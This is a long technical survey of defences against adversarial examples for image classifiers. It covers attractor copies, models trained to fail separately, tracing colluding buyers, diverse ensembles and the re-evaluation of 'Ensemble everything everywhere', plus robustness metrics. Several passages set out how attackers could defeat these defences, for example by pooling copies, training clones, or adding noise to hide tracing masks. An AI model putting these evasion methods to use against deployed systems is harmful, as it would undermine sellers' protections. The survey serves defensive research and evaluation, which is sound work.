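Each copy adds the attractor's output to the original model's output, so a tester can measure how much each part contributes when an attack changes a score. Zhang and colleagues attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and plotted the two contributions for each successful attack. The points formed two clusters with few in between. In the larger cluster, nearly all of the change came from the attractor. The smaller cluster lay near the origin, and the researchers attribute it to images that start near the decision boundary, where the attack affects the original model more.

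When the search pooled eight copies instead of using one, the larger cluster moved modestly but clearly towards smaller attractor contributions. This fits the gradual rise in the success rate and suggests that pooling partly cancels the attractors.

### A weight that changes with the input

Adaptive attractors replace the fixed weight with one that depends on the gap between the original's two highest softmax scores. The weight is large near the decision boundary, close to zero at moderate distances, and large again far from the boundary.

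Far from the boundary, the original's top class has such a large lead that the attractor can have a strong influence without changing the answer. The weight there is

α = (1 − ε) × (highest score − second-highest score) / (attractor's largest output − its smallest output)

where ε is a very small number. Suppose the top two scores are 0.97 and 0.02, and the attractor's outputs range from −1 to 1. Without the factor 1 − ε, the weight would be 0.95/2 = 0.475. In the worst case, the attractor would lower the top score and raise the second by this amount, leaving both at 0.495. Making the weight slightly smaller keeps the original's class in front.

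Near the original's boundary, the purpose is to divert attacks that would otherwise cross it. No formula guarantees that the answer is preserved there, so the researchers set the weight by experiment. They took the CIFAR-10 training images with a gap below 0.2, split them into two groups at 0.1, and chose for each group the largest weight that lowered accuracy by 0.5% on average. Few clean images have such small gaps, so overall accuracy falls only slightly.

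The changing weight is also meant to disrupt iterative searches. A search can settle on a fixed attractor, but if the weight changes with every step, the target keeps moving and the search may go in circles until it runs out of steps.

### Results with up to forty copies

Zhang and colleagues first repeated the experiment on score changes. Fewer attacks succeeded, the attractor now dominated both clusters, and the clusters stayed in place when the pool grew from one copy to eight. The researchers then tested their pooled version of DeepFool, which searches on the combined outputs of the attacker's copies and has full access to them. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. Against fixed attractors, the rate grew linearly with the number of copies, and the researchers expect it to eventually reach 100%.

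They also adapted the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted class. It starts from a distant image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves in random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. In the collusion version, every copy in the pool must misclassify the image at every step. The success rate again grew linearly when the attractors were fixed and much more slowly when they were adaptive. But this attack could handle only small pools, and they say they can't tell whether the rate was levelling off or still rising.

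Adaptive copies had slightly better clean accuracy than copies with fixed attractors. On CIFAR-10, the original classified 96.3% of images correctly, a copy with a fixed attractor 94.5% and an adaptive copy 95.1%. On traffic signs, the figures were 95.8%, 95.3% and 95.4%.

The single-copy tests used three hard-label attacks with an L2 limit of 1.0. The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the attacker's own copy, followed by the replication rate.

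| Dataset and attack | Own copy, fixed | Own copy, adaptive | Replication, fixed | Replication, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 59.1% | 28.8% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 97.5% | 44.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GeoDA | 94.8% | 25.6% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Traffic signs, boundary attack | 79.5% | 44.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs, HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 40.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
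| Traffic signs, GeoDA | 97.5% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 2.0% |

For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, the adaptive weight did not change the replication rate. It helped only by making the attack fail more often on the attacker's own copy.

### Is it gradient masking?

This drop in success on the attacker's own copy is suspicious. The defence doesn't make the original classifier more robust, and the copies are designed to return the original's answer away from the decision boundary. Most of the original's errors should therefore remain, even though the searches no longer find them.

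An attacker can also exploit the weight formula, because it preserves the original's answer wherever the original has a large lead, even if that answer is wrong. If a perturbed stop sign makes the original return "give way" with a lead of 0.95, every copy must return "give way" too. The weight in the middle of the curve is too small to change many answers, so copies can differ from the original mainly where the original's top two classes are nearly tied.

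A minimal-perturbation search is therefore the wrong way to attack these copies. DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, and the boundary attack stays next to the boundary, so both finish where the attractors are strongest. A better attack would continue past the boundary until the original was confidently wrong. The limit of 1.0 probably leaves room for this, since good searches fooled other undefended CIFAR-10 networks with median L2 perturbations of about 0.1.

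An attacker with full access could separate the original from the attractor and attack only the original, without pooling copies. With hard-label access, the attacker could train a clone on a copy's answers, which nearly always match the original's, and use the clone's smoother gradients to look for confident errors. The attacker could also keep only inputs that all copies in the pool still misclassify after small random changes, because these are less likely to lie in a narrow region created by one attractor.

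Zhang and colleagues argue that a search designed to avoid attractors would end up circling in the middle of the U-shaped curve. They report no test of this, and such circling seems unlikely, because the attractor has almost no weight there and the gradients should lead towards the original's boundary. Searches of arXiv found no later evaluation of adaptive attractors, so the 15% is the success rate of one attack that predates the defence. A seller could easily run the missing test by perturbing images until the original is confidently wrong and then running all the copies on them.

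### Training models to have separate errors

Copies built on the same original always share some of its errors. *What's in the box?!* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2021) instead trains a small pool of separate models so that an adversarial example for one does not work on the others. The seller gives each buyer one of these models at random.

Their training is related to methods that make the members of an ensemble fail differently. It penalises gradient alignment, and it also penalises transfer directly. For each pair of models i and j, it adds the penalty

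max(Lᵢ(x + ε∇Lⱼ(x)) − Lᵢ(x), 0)

where L is a model's loss on the correct class. The penalty is positive if a step that harms model j also harms model i. A second version uses an approximation of the gradient's sign, to cover attacks under an L-infinity limit.

Penalising transfer directly was essential. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained three CIFAR-10 models and tested each on adversarial examples made for the others. Accuracy was 21% when they penalised gradient alignment alone, 85.9% with the transfer penalties alone and 96.2% with both. Perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer because the loss is curved, so two perpendicular directions can both lead to errors in the same model.

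They also tested pooling on a set of four models. The attack averaged the raw scores of the models in the pool and changed pixel values by up to 0.031. It reduced the accuracy of every model in the pool to almost zero, but models outside it were hardly affected. For example, model 3 kept 89.9% accuracy against attacks on model 0 alone, 90.8% when the attacker also had model 1, and 96.9% when the attacker had all three others. Pooling made these attacks transfer less well, perhaps because the models have no common original that an attacker could find by pooling them.

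The separation is less reliable in larger sets. With eight models, a version of Carlini-Wagner that aims for high-confidence errors left the other models with an average accuracy of 79.1%. The standard deviation across pairs was 18.6 percentage points, however, so some pairs must be much easier to attack than average. All the tests used members of the set to make the adversarial examples. Testing the set on examples made with an ordinary outside model would show whether its members still share errors that their own gradients no longer reveal.

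The number of models is a bigger problem. Training five together with every pairwise penalty reduced clean accuracy from about 94% to 91.3%. Sampling three models at each training step brought it back to 93.7% and allowed sets of up to eight, at 93.5% clean accuracy. A seller with thousands of buyers would have to give each model to many of them. If there are eight models and the seller assigns them at random, an attacker who buys one copy has a 12.5% chance of getting the victim's model. The chance is 23% with two copies, 49% with five and 74% with ten. An attack on the pooled copies almost always works on any model among them, so two purchases give a higher success rate than the 15% measured for forty adaptive copies.

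### Tracing an adversarial input to its source

A seller who can't prevent attacks may still be able to identify the buyers responsible. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which proposes a defence against transfer, reports that adversarial inputs often revealed which model had produced them, and compares this to traitor tracing in cryptography.

In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add a small network called a tracer to each copy. The tracer is easier to fool than the main classifier, so an attack tends to exploit it and leave a recognisable pattern. The investigator runs the adversarial input through every tracer and compares the outputs for the wrong class and the probable correct class. The copy with the largest difference is the likely source. With five copies on CIFAR-10, this identified the source of up to 98%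 of adversarial inputs.

That figure includes inputs that fooled only the attacker's own copy, which are easy to trace and harm nobody else. In one test with HopSkipJump, the method correctly traced all 892 of these but only 81 of the 108 inputs that also fooled another copy, or 75%. With another attack, it traced 322 of 342 such inputs, or 94%.

When two buyers searched for an input that fooled both their copies, tracing accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Fang and colleagues restored it to 97.5% by training a separate main classifier for each of six copies, with gradients pointing in different directions. They tested this with only one attack and two colluders, and don't say whether identifying only one of the two counts as correct. Their fix requires training a new classifier for every buyer, and the 21% result above suggests that different gradient directions alone may not stop attacks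 from transferring.

Anti-collusion codes are designed to identify everyone who pooled their copies. Trappe and colleagues developed them for digital media, and *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), an undergraduate project, applied them to classifiers. It builds on *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023), which uses random masks to trace a single attacker. The masks make each copy ignore its own set of pixels. Changing those pixels doesn't help fool that copy, so an attack mostly leaves them unchanged.

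Suppose images have three pixels and there are three buyers, A, B and C. A's copy ignores pixels 1 and 2, B's ignores 1 and 3, and C's ignores 2 and 3. If A and C average their adversarial images, only pixel 2 stays nearly unchanged, because it is the only one that both copies ignore. Each pair of copies has a different ignored pixel in common, so the investigator can tell who colluded. In general, the code that assigns ignored pixels must give every group of buyers, up to the chosen size, a different set of shared ones.

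Hu and colleagues score each possible group by the average change in the pixels that all its members' copies ignore, and accuse the group with the lowest score. They need to know the number of colluders in advance. If A attacked alone, pixels 1 and 2 would both be unchanged, so A would score no lower than the pairs A and B or A and C. (The project's own three-buyer example also breaks the rule for such codes, because everything the first copy ignores is also ignored by the second.)

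With ten copies and two colluders, the method identified both in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and attack, compared with about 2% for random guessing among the 45 pairs. It identified single attackers in 91% to 97% of cases. The masks hide about half of each image, which lowered the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 91.0% to 80.9%. The investigator also needs the unaltered image.

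The colluders in these tests mixed finished adversarial images instead of searching jointly. Mixing hid their identities but hardly improved the attack. For one method, the share of other copies fooled rose from 16.9% to at most 18.0%, and for the other it fell from 18.3% to between 12% and 14%. Attackers who know about the masks could also add random noise to the whole image. Noise in the pixels their own copies ignore wouldn't affect those copies and would hide the evidence.

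Sellers of image generators face a similar problem. They can hide a buyer's fingerprint in every image that a copy produces, but buyers can average the parameters of their copies to remove the fingerprints. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, decided against tracing codes, partly because fingerprints may have too few bits for them and partly because tracing works only after buyers have colluded. Instead, they reorder, rescale and change the signs of some parameters differently in each copy, which leaves its images unchanged but makes an average of several copies useless. Merging two copies raised a standard measure of image error from 23 to 79. This defence would not stop the attacks on classifiers described here, because a pooled search combines the copies' outputs without merging their parameters.

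## Training ensembles whose members fail differently

The owner of an ensemble, much like a seller of distributed copies, wants classifiers that do not share their errors. If an input fools one member but not the others, the combined answer should still be correct. Since 2019, researchers have developed several ways to train such ensembles, which often resist attacks aimed at one member. But attacks designed for the whole ensemble have removed most of the robustness first reported.

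### Penalising similar predictions and gradients

The usual approach trains all members together, minimizing the sum of their losses plus a penalty for similarity between members. A member's loss is low when it gives the correct class a high probability. Methods differ mainly in what the penalty compares.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang and colleagues introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), compares the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. It lists these probabilities for each member, scales each list to length 1 and uses the lists as the columns of a matrix M. Training then minimises

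Σ Lᵢ − α H − β log det(MᵀM)

where Lᵢ is the loss of member i, H is the entropy of the average prediction, and α and β are weights. The determinant is 1 if all the lists are perpendicular and 0 if two of them are the same. Suppose one member gives its leftover probability for a stop sign to "give way" and another gives it to "no entry". Their lists are perpendicular, and an attacker who pushes the image towards "give way" gets a head start with only one of them.

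These lists describe only the unaltered image, so two members can prefer different wrong classes and still have boundaries in nearly the same place. The number of classes also limits the method. With ten classes, only nine are wrong, so at most nine lists can be perpendicular to one another. In *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe ADP's gains as minimal on more complex classification tasks.

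Gradient alignment loss (GAL), published by Kariyappa and Qureshi in 2019, compares gradients instead. If gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss at the image, the penalty is

log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

summed over all pairs of members. The exponential gives the most aligned pairs the most weight. By the joint-distance formula, lower alignment should lengthen the perturbation needed to fool every member. There is a geometric limit here too, because the average cosine among m directions cannot fall below −1/(m − 1). For three members this is −0.5, but for eight it is only −0.14, so in a large ensemble GAL can do little better than make the gradients perpendicular.

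### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but an attack moves away from that point. Suppose the original image is at the origin of a plane with coordinates a and b. Moving to (a, b) raises the first member's loss by a and the second's by b + a². The gradients at the origin are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If each member errs once its loss has risen by 1, the joint-distance formula predicts that fooling both takes a perturbation of length 1.41.

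But a step of length 1 along a raises both losses by 1, so an attack on the first member alone also fools the second. By the end of the step, the second member's gradient has turned to (2, 1), and its cosine with the first member's gradient is 0.89. If the curved term were a quarter as large, the shortest perturbation that fools both members would be (1, 0.75), with a length of 1.25. Flattening the loss therefore restores some of the protection expected from perpendicular gradients. Curvature is probably also why a gradient penalty alone did so little to stop transfer between the models that Abdelnabi and Fritz trained.

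*TRS* (2021) therefore penalises the largest gradients it can find in a small region around each training image, in addition to the cosine between the members' gradients. Gradients that stay small throughout the region cannot change much within it.

Zhao and colleagues penalise curvature more directly. They measure it with the Hessian, the table of a loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue, ν, shows how strongly the loss curves upwards in the direction where it curves most. If an attacker must raise the loss by c to cause an error, and the second-order approximation of the loss is accurate, the smallest perturbation has a length of at least

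c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³

The first term is the distance to a flat boundary, as in DeepFool, and the second is the largest amount by which curvature can shorten it. With a gradient of length 1, c = 0.1 and ν = 2, curvature reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.10 to 0.06. Zhao and colleagues say that lower curvature raises both the lower and the upper limit on the perturbation, but the upper limit they give does not include ν.

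One training method adds two penalties to the members' ordinary losses. The first is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of every member's Hessian, and the second penalises alignment between the members' gradients. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries, so the method avoids computing it and instead compares gradients at two nearby points, which gives the product of the Hessian and one vector. In the reported tests, the trained ensembles were more robust than other ensemble defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, including under APGD. However, APGD was designed for single models, and tests with existing attacks had overstated the robustness of earlier diversity methods.

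A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found that lowering this constant made single networks more robust but also made adversarial examples transfer more readily between ensemble members, so an ensemble gained less robustness than its members did. His remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding layers in each pair of members to respond most strongly to perpendicular directions.

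This seems to contradict the reasoning behind TRS, but both can be right. In a smooth network, low alignment at the original image is more likely to persist along the whole perturbation. But smoothness does not produce low alignment, and smooth networks trained without a diversity penalty may well agree more than rough ones. A designer who adds either a smoothness penalty or a diversity penalty should therefore add both.

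### Training members on one another's errors

*DVERGE* (2020) avoids gradient comparisons altogether. It takes two training images, such as a truck and a cat, and slightly alters the cat until one member's internal features resemble those it produces for the truck. A person still sees a cat. The other members then train to classify the altered image as a cat, and the process repeats for every member and many pairs of images. If zⱼ is an image altered to mislead member j, and y is its correct class, member i minimises

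Σ Lᵢ(zⱼ, y), summed over all j other than i

The faint patterns that mislead one member gradually lose their influence on the others. But no member trains on images altered to mislead it, so each one stays easy to fool. Training also leaves out images altered to mislead several members at once, which are the ones someone attacking the ensemble will look for.

Later attacks found many such images. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the lattice climber attack reduced the accuracy of DVERGE and GAL ensembles to almost zero, and the reweighting attack MORA had much the same effect on most of the diversity-trained ensembles it was used on.

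Joint adversarial training addresses this by attacking the ensemble during training. Under voting, one correct member cannot outvote several wrong ones, so *Synergy-of-Experts* (2022) trains each member to handle its own share of the vulnerable inputs. The ensemble can then be right when only one member is, but it needs a way to choose which member to trust, and an attacker can target that too. Deng and Mu prove in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, an ensemble of adversarially trained members makes fewer errors on difficult examples than a single member does. Their training method divides the examples hardest for the whole ensemble among its members and penalises each member's worst errors.

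Another option is to give each member a different task. In an ensemble based on error-correcting output codes, each member divides the classes into two groups, such as animals and vehicles, and no two members use the same division. The ensemble returns the class whose pattern of group memberships best matches the members' answers. If the patterns for two classes differ in nine places, an attacker has to change at least five answers to switch the output from one class to the other. Philippon and Gagné (2023) note in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble-based defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Their code-based ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones, and adversarial training improved them further.

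### From weak defences to "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The idea that several weak defences might combine into a strong one predates these training methods. He, Wei and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) on three combinations, two of which had components meant to complement each other. An attacker who knew the defence could fool all three with small perturbations. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) similarly found that ensembles based on image transformations were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected.

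In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined three ideas and reported much better results. Their network receives four versions of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers make their own predictions, which turns one network into a "self-ensemble". An aggregation rule called CrossMax then combines these predictions.

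An experiment on the ResNet152 network motivated the use of intermediate layers. When the researchers attacked the network's final prediction, the probability of the attacker's class rose only in the last few layers, and classifiers attached to earlier layers still recognised the original object. Because the attack targeted only the final layer, the experiment measures transfer between layers and does not rule out a perturbation that fools many layers together.

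CrossMax is meant to stop one member from dominating. Suppose an attack has fooled member A, which gives "stop", "give way" and "no entry" the scores 0, 20 and 0. Member B gives them 5, 3 and 0, and member C gives them 4, 3 and 0. The average score is 8.7 for "give way" and 3 for "stop", so the ensemble would choose "give way". CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores.

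| Member | Stop | Give way | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| B | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −4 |

It then subtracts the highest value in each column. Here, this changes only the "no entry" column, which becomes −16, −1 and 0. Finally, it takes the median of each column, which is 0 for "stop" and −1 for each of the others, so A's extreme score no longer determines the answer. For self-ensembles, the researchers used the third-highest value instead of the median.

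The order of the steps matters. In a test with ten separate networks and pixel changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 0% in the reverse order and 4% with neither. At 8/255, the accuracy of ensembles that took a plain mean or median fell to about 0%.

The main tests used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, in its version for models with random components. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 41% for the network with multi-resolution inputs, 53% for a self-ensemble and 72% for a combination of three self-ensembles. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 48%. The best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, and they relied on adversarial training, which the new defence did not need.

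These figures were less reliable than they looked, even before anyone tried stronger attacks on the defence. The 72% came from 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The same table lists the accuracy after each attack in the suite, and the lowest on CIFAR-100 is 37.3%, well below the headline 48%. This is probably because the network draws new random noise each time it classifies an image, so it gets some images right when it classifies them again. An attacker who could submit the same image repeatedly would succeed more often than the headline figure implies.

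### The re-evaluation and the reply

In November 2024, a group that included several researchers experienced in breaking defences reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. However, the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and because of a bug, each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change therefore grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255.

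Fort found the error, and the group acknowledged it in December. His *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under an attack that stayed within the limit. He used a stronger model than the demonstration version the group had attacked.

The corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), added authors who had been testing the defence independently. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (a different group from the designers of adaptive attractors) trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. The table shows its accuracy as they improved their attack.

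| Attack, L-infinity limit 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against a plain average, results tried on CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

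The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that ignored CrossMax during the search. It optimised images against the plain average of the layers' scores, then tested them on the real defence. CrossMax was masking the gradient, probably because each class's result depends on only a few members at a time, and these change during the search. An ensemble's combining rule can therefore make adversarial images harder to find without making the ensemble resistant to them.

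Two easy checks would have revealed the problem earlier. The first is to plot the loss around an image. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the loss had many sharp spikes, and holding the random noise constant made it much smoother. The second is to retrain a network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then count how often the attack finds one. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

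The 62% in the table and the 72% in the original claim come from different models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger models behind their best figures, so the re-evaluation does not show exactly how far the accuracy of those models would fall. It also does not contradict Fort's figure of more than 20%, which came from a different model and attack. Still, three self-ensembles trained in the same way would probably not keep most of their advantage against an attack that reduced one from 62% to 11%.

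Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as errors. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model, such as "road" for a picture of a house. Low-resolution images can be this ambiguous, but two images are little evidence of how often this happens, and a short list of options makes agreement easier. When Zhang and colleagues looked at their own adversarial images, only some of the changes resembled the new class. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 11%, because the best network on the leaderboard still gave the original label to 73.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at the same limit.

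One lesson for testers from the dispute is to save the finished adversarial images and check them with a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues now do. This check would have caught their bug. Another lesson is that AutoAttack is not reliable against every ensemble. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that a random ensemble of diverse models could defeat ordinary PGD but not AutoAttack. On CrossMax, however, AutoAttack missed most of the images on which the model could be fooled.

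### When independent failures help

A simple calculation makes diverse ensembles look very safe. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study the many models that fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. They consider an ensemble of k models that takes a majority vote, with k odd. If an attack fools each model with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and the models fail independently, the probability that it fools the vote is at most

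(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

With p = 0.3, this limit is 65% for five models, 16% for 21 and 0.015% for 101. The exact probabilities are lower, at 16% for five models and 2.6% for 21. Adding enough models makes the vote as safe as desired.

Correlated failures change this completely. If the correlation between any two models' failures is at most ρ, the limit becomes

V / (V + k(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

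| Number of models, p = 0.3 | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 60% | 76% |
| 21 | 16% | 43% | 73% |
| 101 | 0.015% | 36% | 73% |
| No limit | 0% | 34% | 72% |

The first column's value for five models exceeds the next one because that column uses a different, looser inequality for small ensembles. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the upper limit on the ensemble's failure rate never falls below 34%, which is worse than the 30% failure rate of a single model, though the ensemble may fail less often than its limit. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula isn't useful, because the average number of fooled models is at most 0.3k, which already means that an attack can fool half of them on at most 60% of inputs, whatever the correlation.

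Both results hold for any attack, including one that targets all the models, but p and ρ depend on the attack. A tester who measures them with images made to fool one model cannot use them to predict the outcome of a joint search.

Suppose three models each err on 5% of the permitted perturbations of an image, independently of one another. Because independent errors sometimes coincide, a random perturbation fools at least two of the models about 0.7% of the time. An attacker who tries 1,000 random perturbations therefore has a more than 99.9% chance of finding one that fools a majority.

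Adding models shrinks the overlap. With 21 models, about one perturbation in a billion fools a majority. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which can move by up to eight levels in either direction, so the number of permitted perturbations has about 3,780 digits. They are far from independent trials, because nearby perturbations have similar effects. There are too many to check, but a gradient search can move towards the overlap without checking them all.

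The same is true of linear models, with no chance involved. Hsu and colleagues prove that an L2 attack of length η on one linear model reduces the margin of another, with weight vector w, by η‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors. For example, two models might have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and margins of 0.6, with attacks limited to length 1. An attack on the first doesn't change the second's margin, so their failures look unrelated. But an attack of length 1 halfway between the two directions reduces both margins by 0.71 and fools both models.

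Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who holds several released models could target them together. They consider this hard because the search takes a lot of computation and a perturbation that fools several diverse models may not exist. They tested the attack on decision trees for six tabular datasets, selecting up to ten trees that disagreed as much as possible. As the attack targeted more trees, it became less effective against each one.

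I doubt that this carries over to image classifiers. The attack on the trees searched exhaustively, and the time it needed grew exponentially. Neural networks have gradients, so Megyeri and colleagues could fool six ImageNet networks at once with a few thousand passes per image. The attack on the trees also had to fool every selected tree, whereas fooling any majority of the members is enough to defeat an ensemble that votes.

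In their image test, Hsu and colleagues used ten classifiers of animal photographs that shared most of their layers. PGD with a limit of 8/255 and only ten steps reduced the attacked model's accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%. The other nine lost more than a third of their accuracy, falling to 61.7% on average, even though the attack did not target them. Hsu and colleagues still describe the transfer as poor, because switching models recovers 17.7 percentage points.

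### One robust network or several diverse ones

None of the tests described here gives both designs the same amount of computation, which a fair comparison would require. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs about eleven gradient computations for each one in ordinary training, so a single robust network can take more computation to train than eight ordinary networks. Once trained, however, it needs only one pass per image, while an ensemble of eight needs eight.

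In the available results, a single adversarially trained network resists an attacker with full access better than an ensemble does. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 11% for the self-ensemble and almost nothing for the DVERGE and GAL ensembles under their strongest attacks. The leading networks are large and use extra data, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. But the single network also did better in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on smaller networks, where adding a second network through boosted adversarial training made the system weaker than the first network alone. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is the only kind of empirical defence in this line of work that later attacks have not broken.

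Combining the two approaches seems to help a little. Together, the four adversarially trained networks in *Strength in Numbers* kept about six points more accuracy than the best of them alone. But they take four times as much computation to run as one network, and a single network four times the size might have gained as much. The gain was also measured with a 2018 attack on averaged predictions, so a stronger search might reduce it.

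Diversity helps more when the attacker cannot access every member. An owner who keeps some models in reserve can switch to one after discovering an attack, without retraining, and the attacker then has to rely on transfer. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness. It lasts only until the attacker gains access to the replacement, and every model the owner reveals also makes it easier to reconstruct the training data. Diverse ensembles may also keep better accuracy on clean images. Three self-ensembles classified 90.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without adversarial training and 87.0% with it.

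For a public system whose parameters might leak, I would start with one adversarially trained network and add members only if they improve accuracy under an attack that targets all of them. If attackers can obtain only one of the models, separate training with a penalty on transfer is the better use of the same computation, because it addresses the attack they can carry out.

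## Measuring the robustness of an ensemble

The choice between one robust network and several diverse ones depends on how each performs under attack. Comparing them at a single perturbation size can rank them wrongly, and measuring accuracy over a range of sizes avoids this problem. A weak attack can still overstate robustness by missing perturbations that would succeed, so testers also need proofs that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed.

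### From an average to a curve

In their DeepFool experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation relative to the length of the image. They use the average over all test images as a robustness score:

score = average of ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Here r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for image x. The score measures the distance to any change of class, even if the original prediction was wrong. A classifier that returned "stop" for every image would have an infinite score. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, LeNet had a higher robustness score than Network in Network (3.0% compared with 2.3%), although it misclassified more images without any attack (22.6% compared with 11.5%).

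An average doesn't show how much the required perturbation varies between images. The score is 2% if every image needs a perturbation of 2%, but also if half the images need 0.1% and the other half 3.9%. An attacker limited to 1% would never succeed in the first case but would succeed half the time in the second.

A robustness curve shows both problems. For each perturbation size ε, it gives the share of images that the classifier still gets right under every known perturbation of size ε or less. Suppose a classifier gets one of five unperturbed images wrong, and the smallest perturbations found that make it misclassify the others are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The curve starts at the clean accuracy of 80% and falls to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.3, 20% at 0.6 and zero at 0.9. A minimal-perturbation search gives the whole curve in one run, while an attack with a fixed size limit needs a separate run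 for each point.

The area under this curve is 0.4, which is also the average of the five distances if the misclassified image counts as zero. The two are always equal, so the area is much the same score as DeepFool's, except that it doesn't divide each distance by the image's length and it counts misclassified images as zero.

### Why a ranking at one size is unstable

Public leaderboards usually rank defences by accuracy at one standard perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues examined 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models, and found that the ranking often depends on the size chosen. At the standard L2 limit of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and another kept 58.9%. At larger limits, the second model was more accurate. It had been trained against perturbations in three norms, while the first had been trained only for the L-infinity norm.

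When the researchers recomputed AutoAttack's L2 ranking at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under the L-infinity norm, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Reversals beyond the standard limit were rarer under L-infinity, where the researchers observed only one. A tester who knows the largest perturbation that matters in practice can compare models at that size, but few testers do.

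### Ensembles of attacks

In this work, "ensemble" can also mean a set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, that runs several searches against the same system and keeps the best result for each image. Adding an attack can only lower the measured robustness or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a classifier can raise or lower it. A tester can run an ensemble of attacks on an ensemble of classifiers.

If every attack in a pool runs on every image, the smallest distance found for each image gives the attack frontier. This is the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce. The Attack Optimality Index, which Cinà and colleagues used to score attacks in AttackBench, compares one attack's curve with the frontier:

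AOI = (A ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here A is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε₀. In the four-image example below, A is 1 and ε₀ is 1.0.

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
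| Area up to 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| AOI | 84% | 95% | 100% |

Neither attack is best on every image, but together they reach the frontier.

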